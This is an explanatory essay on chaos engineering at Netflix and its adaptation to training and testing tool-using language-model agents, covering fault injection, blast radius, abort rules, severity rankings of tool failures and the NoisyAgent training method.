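Netflix has long run a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours so that engineers design services to survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam et al., 2017) describes how this grew into a general method. Programmers tend to test the case in which everything works, so they seldom test the code that handles failures. The paper cites a study in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

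An experiment begins with a steady state, which *Principles of Chaos Engineering* defines as a measurable output that indicates normal behavior. Netflix uses the number of videos users start each second. This number rises and falls predictably over the day, so engineers can compare it with its value at the same time a week earlier. They prefer it to measures such as processor load, which can rise without any viewer noticing.

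The engineers then state what they expect to happen. For example, Netflix has a bookmarks service that records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning, and viewers should start as many videos as before. The engineers run the experiment to try to disprove this expectation. If they already expect the system to fail, O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering*, a book that draws on Netflix's experience, advises them to fix the known weakness before running the experiment.

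### One experiment, step by step

The blast radius of an experiment is the share of users, machines or services exposed to the fault. In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) explain how Netflix's platform limits it, using the bookmarks service as an example:

1. An engineer chooses the fault (every call to the bookmarks service fails) and the service to watch, which runs on 180 servers.
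2. The platform creates two small copies of that service, with two servers each.
3. It randomly assigns 1% of active users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group, and sends each group to its own copy. Calls to the bookmarks service fail only for the experimental group.
4. Every second, it receives counts of successful and failed video starts for both groups. If the faults are clearly hurting viewers, it stops the experiment.
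5. At the end, a statistical program compares the two groups on other measures, such as response time and processor load.

The control group also uses a new, small set of servers, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the servers themselves or the time of day.

*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, by Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017), gives an earlier example with even smaller groups of 0.15% of requests each, for 30 minutes. Both examples are illustrations, not records of particular experiments, but the 2019 paper also says that all the experiments running at once may affect at most 5% of traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are there to respond, and never while Netflix is moving traffic away from a troubled region.

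Netflix engineer Tucker says in the 2021 talk *A Sticky Situation* that users stay in the same group throughout an experiment, which usually lasts 45 minutes to an hour. Otherwise, a user whose request failed could retry, reach an unaffected server and succeed, hiding the problem. Keeping users in one group makes the damage easier to detect but worse for those users.

After a pass, the engineers widen the exposure. The O'Reilly book describes four stages:

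| Stage | Who meets the fault | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test devices | a few devices | obvious breakage |
| Small and spread out | a small share of traffic, across all servers | whether single requests time out and recover properly |
| Small and concentrated | a small share of traffic, sent to particular servers | overload and other hidden limits on those servers |
| Large | users across the live service, with normal routing | effects that spread through shared resources |

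The third stage concentrates the failures on fewer machines, without necessarily exposing more users than the second. A server that copes when a few of its requests time out may collapse when many do. The book recommends continuing until the experiment simulates the largest failure engineers expect the system to handle. Netflix's largest exercise, Chaos Kong, simulates the loss of an entire region, and Netflix has run it monthly.

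Once an experiment passes reliably, engineers automate it and keep repeating it, because each change to the software makes an old pass less informative.

### When to stop

An abort condition ends an experiment early. The O'Reilly book suggests a firm threshold, such as 5% or more of requests failing to return a response. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls this a stop condition in the documentation for its fault injection service, which doesn't require one. To set one, an engineer defines the steady state, creates an alarm for unacceptable performance, and links the alarm to the experiment. When the alarm goes off, the service stops the experiment, and nobody can resume it.

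An abort condition can't detect a problem until the monitoring data arrives. Netflix's main monitoring data was typically five minutes old, so the team built a separate feed with a delay of seconds. Tucker reports that the platform usually stops harmful experiments within two to three minutes.

An automatic stop rule can end harmless experiments. Suppose 2% of requests fail normally, and the platform stops an experiment if at least 5% of the latest 100 requests fail. Chance alone would trigger the stop in about one check out of 20. If the platform checked a fresh batch every second, a harmless experiment would last about 20 seconds on average. With batches of 1,000 requests, false alarms would almost disappear.

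That calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. Basiri and colleagues (2019) report that one device failing repeatedly could sharply raise the error count of its whole group, so they had to raise the stopping threshold for errors substantially. A higher threshold lets real harm continue for longer, and even a good threshold can miss harm to a small group. If videos stop playing on one rare brand of television, the total number of video starts barely changes. Netflix could include more of those televisions in its experiments, but it has been reluctant to expose their owners to more risk.

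Failures can spread even when the experimental group is small. According to the O'Reilly book, failures in some Netflix experiments affected more users than planned, and engineers had to make an emergency stop.

### More users or harsher faults?

Engineers can set a fault's exposure (how many users it affects) separately from its severity (what share of those users' calls fail). Failing every call for 1% of users produces about as many failed calls as failing 1% of calls for all users, but the two experiments test different things. If the software tries each call up to three times and failures are independent, a 1% failure rate makes all three tries fail only about once in a million calls, so the experiment mostly tests whether the software retries. When every call fails, retrying doesn't help, so the experiment tests whether the software can work without the service.

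Netflix uses a program called Monocle to choose which faults to test. For each connection between services, Monocle generates three kinds of experiment, in which calls fail outright, slow down to just under the time limit, or exceed it. All else being equal, it runs the outright failure first rather than starting with milder faults, because it ranks experiments higher if they are likely to find a weakness. It skips any experiment it classifies as unsafe, such as failing a service that has no fallback. Finished software, unlike an untrained agent, doesn't need an easy start, so engineers can begin with a harsh fault and keep the number of affected users small.

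It isn't always obvious which fault is harsher, because a delay can do more harm than an immediate error. In one experiment, Netflix added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Soon every thread (a worker that handles one call at a time) was waiting, and the software had to reject new calls. Netflix's default is ten threads, which can handle only about 11 calls per second if each call takes 900 milliseconds. An immediate error would have freed each thread at once. The remedy was to shorten the time limit.

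The 2019 paper reports that this method found several badly chosen time limits, as well as services that were more important than their owners thought. It doesn't compare outages before and after the platform came into use, so it doesn't show how many outages the method prevents.

### Chaos experiments on language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply chaos engineering to language-model agents, using fault injection and control groups. But the experiments described here use test tasks instead of live users, and none increases exposure to faults after an agent passes a test.

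Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks with no fault injector, with an injector that changed nothing, and with an injector that introduced faults. They included the second condition to check whether the injector itself affected the agent. With two models, three agent frameworks and three repetitions, this came to 1,350 runs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the inactive injector to 3.23 with faults.

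Faults were not the main reason the agent sometimes gave a plausible answer with little or no appropriate use of tools. It did so in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, but also in 21 runs with the inactive injector and 16 with no injector. In about 12% of the runs assigned to the fault condition, no fault occurred, sometimes because the agent made no tool calls. These runs overlap with the 27, and excluding them all increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%.

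*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines four levels of fault, from none to failures in 25–30% of tool calls. The main experiment used only two, none and 15–20%, and tested both regardless of how the agent performed. Agents that alternated between reasoning and calling tools recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while those that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. Reflection didn't help much here, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

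Engineers can control which fault they inject, but not what the agent learns about it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reports a flight change as successful although the reservation hasn't changed. One agent might reread the reservation before telling the customer that the change went through, while another might do so only afterward. Across 1,191 runs with injected faults, He and colleagues identified 44 in which the agent relied on false information and at some point received evidence against it. In 27 of these, the agent failed to check in time and saw the evidence only after first using the information. In the other 17, it already had the evidence but used the information anyway. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, though they probably need different remedies.

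Engineers disagree about whether to run chaos experiments on live systems. *Chaos Engineering* by Basiri and colleagues argues that no test environment can fully reproduce a live one. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice, finds that several authors have reservations because of the risk, but concludes that live experiments are generally preferable if engineers can control the faults. For agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends separate test environments. It advises teams to run experiments at least monthly, decide in advance what counts as acceptable performance, and block releases that fail.

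Escalating faults cautiously makes sense for agents that can change records or spend money. A viewer whose video won't start can press play again after the experiment ends. But if a timeout leads an agent to charge a customer twice, stopping the experiment prevents further faults without refunding the customer. Gremlin, which sells fault-injection tools, promises in its *Introduction to Chaos Engineering* that users can completely undo an experiment. They may be able to undo the injected fault, but not everything an agent did in response.

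### What carries over to ADR?

A good result in a chaos experiment differs from a good result in an ADR boundary test. Engineers running a chaos experiment hope the fault will have no noticeable effect, and they would stop at once if half the exposed users couldn't start a video. For an agent trained with GRPO, however, a 50% success rate is close to ideal.

After a failure, ADR narrows the range and continues training, whereas Monocle doesn't repeat a failed experiment until someone has looked at it. The Netflix team also did the slow, tedious work of checking each apparent weakness before reporting it, because false alarms would have lost them the trust of other engineers. A false alarm in ADR wastes some training time, so ADR can act on noisier results.

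The closest equivalent to blast radius in a simulated shop, where no real customers are at risk, is the share of rollouts that contain faults. Designers might limit that share to preserve the agent's ordinary skills. It is a separate setting from the fault rate within those rollouts, and raising both at once would make it hard to tell which one had lowered the agent's performance.

Control groups would also work well in agent training, because they would show how much of a low score at the boundary is due to the faults. If an agent succeeds in 45% of rollouts at the boundary and in 50% of fault-free rollouts of the same tasks, the faults lower its success rate by only five percentage points.

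Abort rules could also protect training. The training program could pause if the agent's success on clean rollouts fell below a set limit, then restore an earlier version of the agent. Small test batches would cause false alarms too, so the limit should allow for random variation.

Testing one hypothesis at a time is harder to combine with ADR, which varies the other parameters even when it fixes one at its boundary. Designers could run separate tests in which only one kind of fault occurs, but passing such a test would not necessarily show that an agent can withstand other kinds. Netflix once confirmed that its system could cope when a particular service returned errors. It later had an incident when none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not simulated that kind of failure.

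## Can tool failures be ordered by severity?

Designers can rank tool failures of the same kind by severity, since three timeouts in a row are harder to handle than one. But the evidence doesn't support a stable ranking across different kinds. The ranking changes with the measure of harm and with the model, and it can change again while a model trains. This is a problem for automatic domain randomization, because an unordered list of fault types has no next value to move to.

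### Settings that are already numbers

Four settings have an obvious order: the fault rate, the delay, the number of consecutive tool failures, and the share of a result that is missing.

The order is clearest for the fault rate, provided the training program reuses the same random numbers at each rate. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each call and injects a fault when the number is below the rate. Every call that fails at 0.1 then also fails at 0.2, so the harder version of a task contains all the faults of the easier one. The difficulty levels in RLVE nest in a similar way. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes a program that changes the random seed along with the rate, which produces a new set of faults at each level. A particular task can then have fewer faults at 0.2 than at 0.1.

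Tool results can also be ranked by how much is missing, but the harm to the agent doesn't follow that order. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) varied what a tool returned at a fixed point in a task. Agents reached the correct answer in 42.0% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result, and in 55.6% when it returned an empty one. Half a list looks complete, so it gives an agent less reason to suspect a failure than an empty list does. The comparison is imperfect, since some of the partial results contained altered numbers instead of missing rows. Still, if agents do worst when only part of a result is missing, ADR's boundary tests would miss it.

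### An expired credential or a stale price?

An expired credential stops the agent from completing its task, but the agent detects the failure. If a tool returns a stale price, the agent can complete the task and give the customer false information. Which failure is worse depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment puts numbers on this choice. They ran four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. Every task had a second route to the answer. A separate model then graded each final answer against the known one. Five of the nine faults show the pattern:

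| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |

Permission errors reduced correct answers the most, but partial results led to the most false answers for each of the four models. The 38.3% figure is probably an underestimate, because the partial-results fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

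An expired credential corresponds to the "login required" row. None of the nine faults is a stale price, but a partial result also looks normal. Suppose a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as an honest failure. The total harm per 100 runs is then 53.4 + 13.2*c* for the login error and 22.2 + 38.3*c* for the partial result. These are equal at *c* = 1.24, so the partial result is the worse fault if a wrong answer is at least a quarter worse than an honest failure. Permission errors and partial results are equally harmful when *c* is about 2.4. A pass-or-fail reward sets *c* to 1, which makes both access errors worse than the partial result. Many shop owners would probably choose a higher value.

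Kraishan measured several stages of the agent's response separately. Each faulty trial had one fault in one of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. For the silent fault, the program changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. An agent "recovered" if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

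| Fault | Treated as a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The wrong value was the hardest fault to notice, the missing tool was the hardest to recover from, and the renamed parameter added the most steps. Two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time (first row), so a comparison with perfect agreement would have made every fault look harmful. Against the 63.3% baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

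Wrong values look mild in the recovery column partly because that column measures only the agent's effect on the environment. An agent can read a wrong price and repeat it to the customer, yet still leave the database correct.

Detecting a fault and acting on it also seem to be separate skills. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate.

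### Ranking by design

Designers can impose an order on tool failures by deciding in advance which conditions count as harder. Gupta's ReliabilityBench does this with a single level, λ. At each level, every fault type has its own probability, and these add up to roughly λ. Each level therefore sets both a total fault rate and a chosen mix of faults.

A higher total failure rate doesn't guarantee a harder task when the mix of failures differs. In the four-call water-bottle example, an agent that always retries completes every errand if 30% of calls time out once and then work. If only 10% of calls hit a tool that stays broken, and no other tool can replace it, the same agent completes 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of errands.

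Keeping the mix fixed avoids this reversal, but the designer can't see which fault the agent has learned to handle and must still decide where silent faults belong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* puts seven kinds of detectable fault on one scale and tests plausible wrong outputs separately.

Iannillo and colleagues' injector has separate settings for what goes wrong, how long it lasts and which calls it affects, rather than a single severity level. This is closer to how tools fail, although the bug reports they mined contain very few examples of some combinations. Of 104 transient failures, 97 were explicit errors and only two involved wrong or malformed content. Because brief faults often go unreported, we can't tell from these counts how much training each combination should get.

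### Ranking by the recovery a fault needs

It is more principled to rank faults by what the agent must do about them. Waiting and trying again seems easier than correcting the call, which seems easier than finding another tool. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a short version of this scheme, with cases where the agent must retry, cases where it must switch tools, and cases that are impossible.

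Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a longer list in *Agent-Reflex*, based on observed errors. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. A language model sorted the errors into eight families, and some errors fell into more than one.

| Family | Share | Suggested recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | retry with waits, then try another endpoint |
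| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | refresh the credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | check whether anything changed, then retry |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | check the identifier or search for the resource |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | correct the call |
| Unspecified execution error | 8.3% | read the error and choose a response |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | wait, combine requests or switch provider |
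| Network connection | 0.3% | retry |

The table is useful for teaching recovery, but it doesn't rank failures cleanly. A server error may need one retry or a different endpoint, and the agent can't tell which from the first message. The table also leaves out silent faults, because Dong and colleagues built it from results that were visibly errors.

Success also doesn't fall steadily as the required recovery gets more demanding. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a timeout cleared on half of all retries, while a "not found" error never cleared and forced the agent to look elsewhere. Agents still answered correctly about equally often, 60.0% of the time with timeouts and 58.6% with "not found" errors. Permission and login errors both persisted, but their success rates differed by 27 percentage points. Some of these differences may come from the tasks, since not every fault could occur in every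 task.

This ranking also has to place failures that make the task impossible at the top, even though the correct response, stopping, is the easiest to carry out. An agent that gives up after any error would perfectly handle the fault ranked as most severe, but would fail when a single call timed out.

Dong and colleagues trained on their eight families of failures without ranking them. They built 557 simulated environments modeled on widely used tool servers and replaced each tool result with an error with probability 0.2. Every family was equally likely, so network errors appeared about as often as server errors, although they were over a hundred times rarer in the logs. They kept a faulty task only if recovery was possible. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks to extract 1,170 recovery rules, which they used to generate corrected attempts for a small model to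 imitate.

Dong and colleagues then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using groups of eight rollouts, two of which contained faults. They calculated each rollout's advantage against the whole group. An agent that handles a fault sensibly but still fails is therefore compared with agents that faced no fault, and training discourages what it did. But including rollouts without faults makes it less likely that all eight fail, in which case the agent would learn nothing from the task.

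On simulated customer-service tasks with tool faults, the trained model succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the model it started from. Most of this gain reflects greater general ability, because success on tasks without faults also rose, from 26.2% to 62.1%. With faults, the trained model kept about 62% of its fault-free score, and the original kept about 54%. An agent can therefore learn from faults that nobody has put in order, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether an order would have helped.

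### Ranking by measured loss

The most direct way to rank tool failures is to inject one kind at a time and measure how much success drops. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a wide range of models in *AgentNoiseBench*. A language model rewrote the tools' results, following instructions that the researchers had tuned to lower a strong reference agent's performance while keeping each task solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model. On average, execution failures did the most harm, while incomplete results were relatively mild.

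The average obscures a sharp difference between two OpenAI models. The table shows how many percentage points each lost in two simulated services, one for in-store purchases and one for deliveries.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, in-store | o3, in-store | GPT-5.2, delivery | o3, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | 11 | 11 | 33 | 30 |
| Incomplete result | 23 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Misleading content | 16 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
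| Factual error | 8 | 5 | 14 | 12 |

In the in-store service, incomplete results were the worst fault for GPT-5.2 and the mildest for o3. In the delivery service, the four faults had the same order of severity for both models. A ranking measured on one model or service can therefore be wrong for another.

The reversal would be weak evidence by itself because the published scores contain some oddities. Two different models have identical in-store scores for every condition, and GPT-5.2's clean delivery score is 62.1% in one table and 51.0% in another.

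*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar reversal. It tested five agent configurations on twelve kinds of fault, running each agent ten times on each fault. On one data-quality fault, an agent using DeepSeek passed nine tests and one using GPT-4.1 mini passed one. On another, both passed five. The second fault was the hardest of the four data-quality faults for DeepSeek, but it was much easier than the first for GPT-4.1 mini. Ten tests is a small sample, but the gap between nine passes and one is large.

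The order of the broad categories was more consistent within *AgentCheck*, where all five configurations did better on execution faults than on data-quality faults, but the average result in *AgentNoiseBench* was the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that faults in the middle of a task hurt most models more than faults near the beginning or end, so the severity of even a single kind of fault depends on when it occurs.

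Training can also change the ranking. Chen and colleagues trained a small model under nine kinds of fault and gave it a memory, a block of text describing which tools could replace one another and how often recovery had worked. When the model was tested with this memory before and after training, its success on rollouts with a changed tool interface rose from 27.5% to 40.0%, which moved that fault from second hardest of the nine to second mildest. Success on rollouts with partial results rose by only 4.5 percentage points, and that fault became the hardest.

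The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.30, where 1 would mean the orders were identical and 0 would mean they were unrelated. But after training, success rates for all nine faults were within seven percentage points of one another, so much of the new order could be noise. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and a rollout could contain several different faults. The memory changed the order even without training. Before Chen and colleagues added it, server errors were the hardest fault (6.2% success) and factual errors the mildest (33.8%). With it, success was slightly higher on server errors (31.2%) than on factual errors (29.2%).

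The order of severity is almost certain to change somewhat during training. If a program trains mainly on the most harmful fault and the training works, that fault becomes less harmful. The program could measure the order again, but it would need roughly 770 rollouts per fault, or more than 6,000 for eight faults, to distinguish success rates of 60% and 55% at about two standard errors. The new measurement would also start to go out of date as soon as training resumed.

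### A ladder for one tool

The product lookup in the water-bottle errand shows to what extent tool failures can be ordered by severity. Suppose the shop has a second catalog with the same prices.

| Rung | What happens to the lookup | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It times out once | Call it again |
| 2 | It times out three times, then works | Keep trying, with longer waits |
| 3 | It fails for the whole task | Use the second catalog |
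| 4 | Both catalogs fail for the whole task | Explain the problem and pass the customer to a human |

The first two rungs lie on a numerical scale, the number of consecutive failures, which suits ADR well. Suppose an agent never uses the second catalog, retries after each failure with probability 0.9, and otherwise always succeeds. Its success rate is 0.90 with one failure, 0.81 with two and 0.73 with three. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate would widen the range to three failures and keep it there until the agent retried about 93% of the time. Because success falls gradually, GRPO would still have a mixture of successful and failed attempts.

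Rung 3 requires a different skill, and practice on rung 2 could interfere with learning it. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents repeated a visibly failing call when the fault was persistent. Agents that retried at least three times reached the correct answer in 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for those that retried at most once. This difference doesn't prove that retrying caused the failures, because the low-retry group includes faults that produced no visible error, and agents may retry most when they have no good alternative. But more retries can't fix a tool that stays broken, and they use up the agent's limited number of steps.

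ADR assumes that an agent that can cope at the boundary of the range can also cope inside it. Rung 4 breaks this assumption, because an agent that hands every customer to a human at the first timeout passes rung 4 but fails rungs 1 to 3. Designers should therefore keep rung 4's impossible tasks out of the range and test them separately, with their own definition of success.

Silent corruption belongs on its own branch because the lookup appears to work. The size of the error is a poor guide to severity. A price that is wrong by ten cents is hard to notice but does little harm. A price a hundred times too high could do more harm, but the agent is likely to notice it. The worst errors are probably somewhere in between. But a pass-or-fail reward penalizes any wrong price equally, so the smallest errors become the hardest cases because they are the hardest to notice.

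Failures in this branch are better ordered by how far the agent must look for evidence of the error. The agent can spot a negative price from the result alone. Other errors contradict something it read earlier, and harder ones can be found only by checking the second catalog. If no available source contains the right price, the agent can't detect the error, so that case should be left out of training, like rung 4.

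Even this order depends on which calls the agent makes later. In the flight-change example from He and colleagues, one agent might check the second catalog for another reason and discover that the price is stale, while another might finish without seeing a contradiction.

### One scale, several scales or a partial order?

A partial order, in which some pairs of failures can be ranked and others can't, fits this evidence best. Three timeouts are worse than one, and an error that an agent can find only by checking a second catalog is harder to detect than a negative price. But a timeout and a stale price have no fixed order.

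For training, designers can use several scales, one for each kind of fault that varies by degree. ADR can widen the range of consecutive timeouts or fault rates. Agents need separate practice at switching tools and checking suspicious results, so each skill should have a share of the rollouts from early in training, much as DORAEMON would allow. A single level is still convenient for comparing agents under a fixed mix of faults, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of severity.

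Even a stable ranking by success rate wouldn't be enough for ADR, which also requires that an agent able to handle a harder fault can handle an easier one. None of these studies tested that across kinds of fault. Agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment did about equally well with timeouts and missing files, but learning to handle one might not teach an agent to handle the other.

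## Does gradual widening help language-model agents?

Gradual widening may help language-model agents a little, but the evidence is thin. In the experiment most like ADR, training with faults made agents more robust, but raising the faults' difficulty in stages added only 1.5 percentage points over keeping it fixed, which could be chance. Keeping part of the training free of faults mattered far more. Adaptive difficulty has stronger support in training on reasoning puzzles, where no tools fail. In an experiment with desktop software, an agent trained under growing interruptions coped with them slightly worse than one trained without any.

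### A gate that uses clean rollouts as a control

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) describes NoisyAgent, the closest counterpart of ADR for tool-using agents. The method trains an agent on customer-service tasks under two kinds of noise. User noise makes the simulated customer's requests ambiguous, contradictory or padded with irrelevant detail. Tool noise replaces the results of some tool calls with errors, or makes them incomplete, misleading or cluttered with needless text. A separate language model makes these changes, while the task and the standard for success stay the same.

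Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts the same task many times. Some of these rollouts are clean and the rest are noisy.
2. The program calculates advantages separately for the clean and the noisy rollouts.
3. It subtracts the success rate of the noisy rollouts from that of the clean ones.
4. If this gap is below 0.05 for a kind of noise, the program makes that noise harder and applies it to a larger share of the rollouts. For tool noise, harder means more frequent.

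Training starts with only clean rollouts, and noisy rollouts never make up more than half. There is no gap until some rollouts are noisy, so something else must trigger the first increase. The appendix mentions a plateau in performance.

Computing advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts, as in step 2, changes what the agent learns. Suppose three of four clean rollouts succeed and one of four noisy rollouts does. In a single group of eight, every success would have an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the one noisy success gets +1.73 and each noisy failure −0.58, while the one clean failure gets −1.73. Training then gives the most weight to the success despite tool faults and the failure without them. Dong and colleagues used a single group of eight, which does not separate clean rollouts from noisy ones.

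One drawback of separate groups is that the agent learns nothing when every noisy rollout in a group fails. Larger groups make this less common. At a success rate of 5%, all the noisy rollouts fail about two times in three in a group of eight, but only about one time in five in a group of 32.

ADR compares the agent's score at a boundary with a fixed standard. NoisyAgent compares the agent's score under noise with its clean score on the same tasks, much as chaos engineers compare exposed users with a control group. This comparison isolates the effect of the noise from the difficulty of the tasks, and it makes separate boundary tests unnecessary. But Chen and colleagues describe no rule for reducing the noise again, so an increase that happens by luck is permanent.

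Luck could play a large part in whether the measured gap crosses the threshold. The main text gives a batch of 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each, but the appendix gives 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, half the rollouts are noisy and the program measures the gap on one batch, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02 with the larger batch and 0.04 with the smaller. The smaller batch's standard error is nearly as large as the threshold. The estimate is even less precise early in training, when few rollouts are noisy.

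### How much did NoisyAgent help?

Chen and colleagues trained two language models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on six simulated services, including a shop, an airline and a food-delivery service. The noisy tests came from AgentNoiseBench, which adds both user noise and tool noise. The strongest rival overall was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that NoisyAgent also uses for its updates, trained on clean rollouts alone. Averaged over the six services, the success rates were:

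| Model and test | Untrained | Clean training (GSPO) | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, clean test | 19.3% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| 8B, noisy test | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| 32B, clean test | 28.7% | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| 32B, noisy test | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

NoisyAgent had the highest score in every service, for both models, with and without noise. It beat clean training by about 4 to 5 points on the noisy tests and 1 to 2 points on the clean ones, so training with faults did not make the agent worse at working without them.

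Clean training made the models better at everything but also more sensitive to noise. Noise lowered the smaller model's score by about 4.5 points before training, 6.5 points after clean training, and about 4 points after training with NoisyAgent. NoisyAgent therefore made the model far more capable while leaving it roughly as sensitive to noise as before training.

The agent also made fewer tool calls in the shop with noise, 11.4 per task compared with 13.7 after clean training, and wrote about twice as much to the customer. Fewer calls could mean less pointless retrying, but they could also mean less checking, and an agent has to look up a price again to notice that it's stale. Chen and colleagues examined 23 shop tasks that NoisyAgent completed and the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one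 case, a customer had confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse, and the model began recommending desk lamps. Since the comparison was with the untrained model, clean training might also have fixed much of this.

Some of the improvement may come from handling confusing customers rather than tool faults, because no run used tool noise alone. The noise in training also closely resembled the noise in the test. Eight of the twelve people who wrote the NoisyAgent paper had also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the two projects share most of their categories of tool noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agent would handle unfamiliar kinds of fault.

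### The schedule or the clean rollouts?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They did this only for the 8B model on the food-delivery service.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
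| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

The full method scored 5.5 points higher than clean training. Mixing noise of fixed difficulty with clean rollouts accounted for 4 of those points, and the schedule added the other 1.5. Putting noise in every rollout lowered the score by 8.25 points, more than five times the drop from removing the schedule.

The scores are consistent with 100 tasks attempted four times each, so 1.5 points is six extra successes in 400 attempts. The standard error of that difference is nearly 3 points. The 5.5-point gain from the full method is about two standard errors, and the 8.25-point loss is about three. These figures somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because the agent always chose its most likely next words in the tests, which makes its four attempts at a task resemble each other. Each row also appears to come from a single training run.

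Putting noise in every rollout removed the clean rollouts but also at least doubled the amount of noise, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The gap also can't be calculated without clean rollouts, so the gate could not have worked as designed, and Chen and colleagues don't explain what replaced it. Runs with noise in 25%, 50% and 75% of rollouts would show whether the agent needs some clean rollouts or just does worse with too much noise.

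It is also unclear why constant noise did so much damage. Even on the clean test, the agent finished only one point above the untrained model. The noise in the test lowered the untrained model's success rate only from 13.75% to 11.75%, so training noise of similar strength would have left nearly as many successes to learn from as clean training. Either the training noise was much harsher than the test noise, or it damaged learning in some way other than by reducing successes, perhaps by making the link between an action and its result less reliable.

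Like OpenAI's robot-hand work, the experiment had no run in which the difficulty rose on a fixed schedule. So even if the 1.5-point difference is real, it may come from starting at a low difficulty rather than from waiting until the agent was ready before raising it.

### When a small gap means nothing

The gap between clean and noisy success can't be larger than the clean success rate. If an agent succeeds in 4% of clean rollouts and 2% of noisy ones, the gap is 0.02 and the gate raises the difficulty, even though noise halved the agent's success rate. The gap would be only 0.04 if the agent failed every noisy rollout, so an agent that fails nearly every clean rollout always passes the gate.

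One remedy is to count the gap only after the agent's clean success reaches a floor. The table compares three rules. The floor is 0.5, and the ADR gate uses the thresholds from the earlier fault-rate example, 0.8 for widening and 0.5 for narrowing.

| Clean success | Success with faults | Gap below 0.05 | ADR gate | Gap below 0.05, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | raise | lower | hold |
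| 0.60 | 0.57 | raise | hold | raise |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | hold | raise | hold |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | raise | raise | raise |

The agent in the second row struggles with the tasks rather than the faults, so the ADR gate holds it back unnecessarily. In the third row, the ADR gate allows further widening even though faults still lower the agent's score by 13 points. A gate based on the gap, with a floor, handles both cases sensibly.

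NoisyAgent's models come close to the case in the first row. Before training, the 8B model succeeded in 1.75% of attempts on the travel-booking service without noise and 0.75% with it. The gap between the two rates was below five points in four of the six services, so in those four the model already met the gate's standard for having adapted to the benchmark's noise. Training presumably started with milder noise, which would make the gap even smaller.

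The floor has to suit the task. The full method brought the 8B model to only 22.25% on clean delivery tasks, so a floor of 0.5 would have kept noise out of that service throughout training. Designers could set the floor slightly above the model's starting score, or drop tasks that the model almost never completes. Chen and colleagues did select training tasks from three of the services by the model's pass rate, but they kept those with medium to low rates.

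Another option is to measure the share of its clean success that a model keeps under noise. On the shop tasks, the 8B model's share rose from 68% before training to 76% after NoisyAgent, even though it lost 11.2 points to noise both times. This ratio is unreliable when both success rates are tiny, so the measure would also need a floor.

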